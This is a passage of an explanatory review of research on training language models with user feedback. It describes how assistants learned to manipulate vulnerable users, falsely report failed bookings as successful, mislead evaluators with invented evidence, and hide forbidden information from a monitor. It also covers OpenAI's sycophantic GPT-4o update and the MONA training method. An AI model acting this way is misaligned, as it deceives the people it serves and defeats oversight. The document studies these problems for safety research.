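Nineteen people then talked to the chatbot while a dashboard displayed the probes' predictions. After six turns, the predictions about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. The chatbot's answers often matched the wrong predictions too. For example, it suggested dresses to a man the probes had classified as a woman. This is some evidence that the chatbot also uses such information when nobody interferes with its activations, although the wording of the conversation could have caused the probes and the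 chatbot to make the same mistake independently.

Experiments by Holmov and colleagues support the same conclusion, but a chatbot isn't strategic just because it uses information about its user. A chatbot that suggests dresses to women may only be reproducing what people usually recommend to women. Training on users' approval, however, gives a chatbot an incentive to choose its answer based on how the particular user would react.

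### Four jobs and simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of this training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model already trained for safety, in four kinds of task.

| Job | Situation | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling | The user wants to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs, and likes support for it | To encourage the user, sometimes with practical advice |
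| Booking | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see this | To claim success, talk the user out of the trip, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
| Political questions | The wording of the question reveals the user's opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

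Other language models played the users and rated the assistant's replies. The conversations started from about 128,000 different situations and lasted only one or two turns.

The training method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each conversation, which is the kind of feedback companies get free from their users. In each round, the assistant talked to simulated users. Training then made replies like those in the best-rated conversations more likely and replies like those in the worst-rated ones less likely. The new version talked to more users, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped improving. The method relied on random variation to produce replies that users liked better, and did not search for manipulative ones.

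Before this training, the model nearly always behaved well, except in some cases in the advice job, though it already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Like the people who rated the robot hand, the booking users could judge only what the system showed them, so a false report of success earned as much approval as a real booking. An assistant can learn this from the ratings without working out what any particular user believes.

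The advice job depended more on the user's reactions. If the assistant persuaded users to try the harmful activity, the simulation gave them a good experience, and they tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The assistant's first reply therefore affected its later reward by influencing what the user decided to do. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic, since people aren't usually grateful to someone who recommended smoking. But some users might enjoy a harmful activity long enough to rate the assistant highly.

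### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

In the first version of the counselling job, every user rewarded encouragement to do harm. Real users would vary, so Williams and colleagues then created two groups of users. Those the prompt described as gullible or too dependent on the assistant still approved of harmful encouragement, while those it described as independent preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while treating everyone else properly.

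It may seem surprising that such a small group had any influence. Suppose independent users approve of sound advice 80% of the time and of harmful encouragement 20% of the time, while gullible users have the opposite preferences. If 2% of users are gullible, an assistant that gives everyone sound advice earns approval in

$$0.98 \times 0.8 + 0.02 \times 0.2 = 78.8\%$$

of conversations. One that encourages only the gullible users earns 80%. The difference is tiny overall, but in a conversation with a gullible user, encouragement raises the chance of approval by 60 percentage points. As long as the prompt distinguishes the two groups and training includes enough gullible users, the assistant can learn a separate response for them.

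The results held when the descriptions of the two groups differed in ways other than gullibility, so any trait that correlates with generous ratings may be enough for a model to identify users it can exploit. Users are easier to exploit than the paid annotators who rate replies for AI companies, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it and can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

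After this training, the assistant had a strategic user model in the behavioural sense, because it chose replies by how each kind of user would rate them. Myopic training was enough to produce this behaviour, since each counselling conversation lasted one turn. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten turns and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two turns. However, the training was unstable, so this result is weak evidence about what a better method would do.

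They also had a trained assistant write out its reasoning before it replied, to look for signs of a plan. In this reasoning, the assistant nearly always defended harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often showed a willingness to deceive people for their own supposed benefit. This is weak evidence of intent, because written reasoning doesn't reliably reflect what determines a model's answer. But it suggests that an inspector who looks only for openly hostile plans could miss a manipulative assistant.

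### Safety training and filters

Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety data into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up three quarters of the total.

They had more success when another model, GPT-4o-mini, removed harmful conversations from the training data. They tested a general instruction to look for harm, a list of principles, and a five-point scale, with anything rated above 2 removed. In another version, the assistant trained on the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best, and their benefits weren't additive when combined.

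In the booking job, filtering stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The assistant learned to discourage people from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often failed to flag this as harmful. A user would eventually discover a missing flight, but might never suspect that the assistant had raised the weather because of a software error.

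The filter was better at spotting harm in the counselling and political jobs, but the assistant still learned harmful behaviour there from borderline conversations that the filter let through. Training on mild examples of a behaviour can apparently produce stronger forms of it.

Standard tests did not reliably expose the problem either. On public benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily), the trained assistants often scored about the same as the original model. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the differences disappeared. Adding safety data improved the counselling assistant's scores without making it much safer. A benchmark is unlikely to catch behaviour that appears only with certain users unless it includes such users, which means testing the assistant on situations like those in its training.

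All of these users were simulated. Williams and colleagues argue that the danger would be real even if only a small minority of people behaved like the simulated users, but they didn't test this. Testing it would mean repeatedly exposing vulnerable people to an assistant that was learning to manipulate them.

### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied real people in a less dangerous setting. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the family of methods that Christiano and colleagues helped to establish. Language models answered questions about long stories and argued for their answers in one task, and wrote computer programs in the other. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

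Wen and colleagues trained the models on automatic substitutes for human approval. For the story questions, they tried one reward learned from evaluations of similar arguments and another learned from people's general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programs, they rewarded the model mainly for passing the two easiest tests, because people checking a program tended to write only a few simple tests. The evaluators then judged the models' work from before and after this training.

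| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong work they approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, evaluations of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' work, although the work was hardly more likely to be correct. The models had become better at inventing evidence and at defending wrong answers consistently. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. Evaluators spent at least as much time on the work produced after training as on the work produced before it, so the higher approval wasn't due to carelessness.

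*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) later examined the code and raised serious doubts about the cause. Training had cut the stories so short that the language model couldn't have worked out the answer in about 86 to 88% of cases, and the reward model wasn't given the story. Training could therefore hardly improve the language model's accuracy, but it could still make its arguments more convincing.

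Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model that could read the full stories, and several other corrections. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward network, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. The first result may therefore depend on details of the older set-up as well as on the missing text.

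They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the programming model. In the programming task, though, they found that about a third of the problems were also cut short, and that a tight length limit may have encouraged dense code.

The evaluators did make mistakes, but those mistakes are weak evidence that ordinary training on approval makes a model more misleading when both the model and its judge have the facts. Users often lack the facts, though, as the booking assistant's customers did.

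The criticism also affects the study by Williams and colleagues, who had cited these results as supporting evidence from real people. Micah Carroll worked on both that study and the critique. In the critique, he and his co-authors still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they point out that companies have already had trouble with products trained on users' ratings.

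### An update that users liked

The best-known case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT is a general assistant, but its training included the same kind of feedback that Williams and colleagues had simulated. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

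OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

OpenAI believes that the new reward and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The results of OpenAI's standard tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway, partly because a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

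That trial was very unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings as the training, and a model that has learned to please people should score well on those ratings. Choosing between versions this way also adds an outer round of selection, like the one that changed the behaviour of short-sighted recommenders.

OpenAI's account is good evidence that training on user approval can push a deployed assistant in a harmful direction, though it can't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. It contains no evidence that the model picked out vulnerable people. A model can praise everyone without any information about the individual, but to validate a particular person's anger it must at least detect that anger.

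### Where sycophancy begins

Training on approval may strengthen sycophancy that models already have. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces sycophancy through three families of open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, whose developers published versions from each stage of training. Most of it seems to arise earlier, when models learn to predict text and then to imitate example answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines how training on preferences can make it worse. It measures "reward tilt", roughly how far the reward favours agreement, and finds that this predicts which way a model's behaviour drifts.

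These findings are compatible because a model can pick up the habit of agreeing in earlier training, and the reward then determines whether the habit grows. Developers commonly penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, as the developers of the Diplomacy program Diplodocus did to keep it close to human play. Suppose a model agreed with users' mistakes 20% of the time before the reward was applied. If the penalty has a strength of $\lambda = 0.1$ and agreeing earns 0.1 more reward than correcting, the formula for Diplodocus gives a new rate of 40%. If correcting earns 0.1 more, the rate falls to 8%.

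Sycophancy that comes from imitation needn't be strategic, because people in the training text often agree with each other, but it can still do harm. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compares two groups of novices solving problems, one with an assistant that always echoed their beliefs and one with an assistant that corrected them. It warns that assistants that echo users' beliefs mislead them. The researchers built in the difference between the assistants, so the experiment tests the effects of sycophancy but not how training produces it.

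### Assistants with a memory

An assistant that remembers earlier conversations can observe far more of its user. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) argue in *The User-In-Context Framework* that users of such an assistant are partly responding to something their own past behaviour has shaped, so the chatbot in the 500th exchange differs from the one in the tenth. They offer this as a framework for research and don't test it.

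An assistant's memory of past conversations could supply the clues that Williams and colleagues put into their prompts. If the assistant has learned to flatter people who reward flattery, this memory would help it recognise them. OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a general increase.

Training remains myopic if developers reward each reply only for the rating it receives, even when the assistant can look back over a year of conversations. The training horizon grows when they also reward a reply for what happens later, such as whether the user returns the next week. An assistant could then gain by making someone dependent on it, even if doing so earned a poor rating at first.

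Fabes and colleagues cite a four-week randomised experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which the type of conversation and the use of text or voice influenced how emotionally dependent people became. Training an assistant on a long-horizon reward could therefore affect such dependence. There is little public evidence on whether any company's training has taught an assistant to encourage it.

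### Approval before the outcome

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to train an assistant to plan ahead without giving it a reason to manipulate later events. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. An overseer, either a person or a program, judges how useful each action is likely to be for the future, and the system trains only on its immediate reward plus that judgement.

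An ordinary system learns to choose actions that maximise $r_t + \delta r_{t+1} + \delta^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. Under MONA, the system maximises

$$r_t + A_t,$$

where $A_t$ is the overseer's approval of the current action. The system can still learn to take a step that pays off much later, but only if the overseer expects it to pay off. If an action would secretly make a later reward easier to get, that later reward no longer counts in its favour.

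In a test similar to the robot hand case, a simulated agent had to push one of two boxes into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. The agent earned 1 for each box and lost 0.01 at every step. It could block the camera with one box and so get both into the hole. This increased its total reward if it took fewer than 100 extra steps, and agents with a long enough horizon learned to do it. The MONA agent didn't, because blocking the camera brought no immediate reward and no extra approval from the overseer.

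In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very simple tests that were easy to pass. Training with MONA produced a model that earned less measured reward but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

The last test involved loan applications. The model had to rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewrite alone. Farquhar and colleagues arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in the tone of the rewrite. The same finances sounded worse if the applicant was English than if she was Welsh, and changing only the nationality greatly reduced the model's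 score. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

The method's drawback is that the system can't learn a good plan if the overseer doesn't see its value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought developers could still handle by monitoring. They were more concerned about future systems whose plans people may be unable to judge.

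The overseer must also give approval without seeing what the action leads to. In one version of the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The model being trained soon learned again to hide the nationality in its summaries, because doing so influenced the copy's decision.

MONA does not prevent sycophancy within a single reply. If a user approves of flattery as soon as she reads it, training rewards even a fully myopic system for flattering her. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Liang and others to reduce sycophancy by showing evaluators the simulated consequences of a reply before they rate it. An evaluator who sees that a customer ends up without a flight won't reward the reply that falsely confirmed the booking. But this makes approval depend on outcomes, which could bring back the longer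 schemes that MONA prevents. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to keep approval independent of outcomes and help evaluators judge single replies in other ways.

For the booking assistant, the choice of overseer would probably matter more than the horizon. A customer who can't see the failed booking would approve of the false confirmation under MONA too, but a reviewer who saw the error message could reject it. The advice assistant is a better candidate for MONA, because part of its reward came later, from users who had followed its harmful advice. An overseer who judged the advice when the assistant gave it would have no reason to approve of it.
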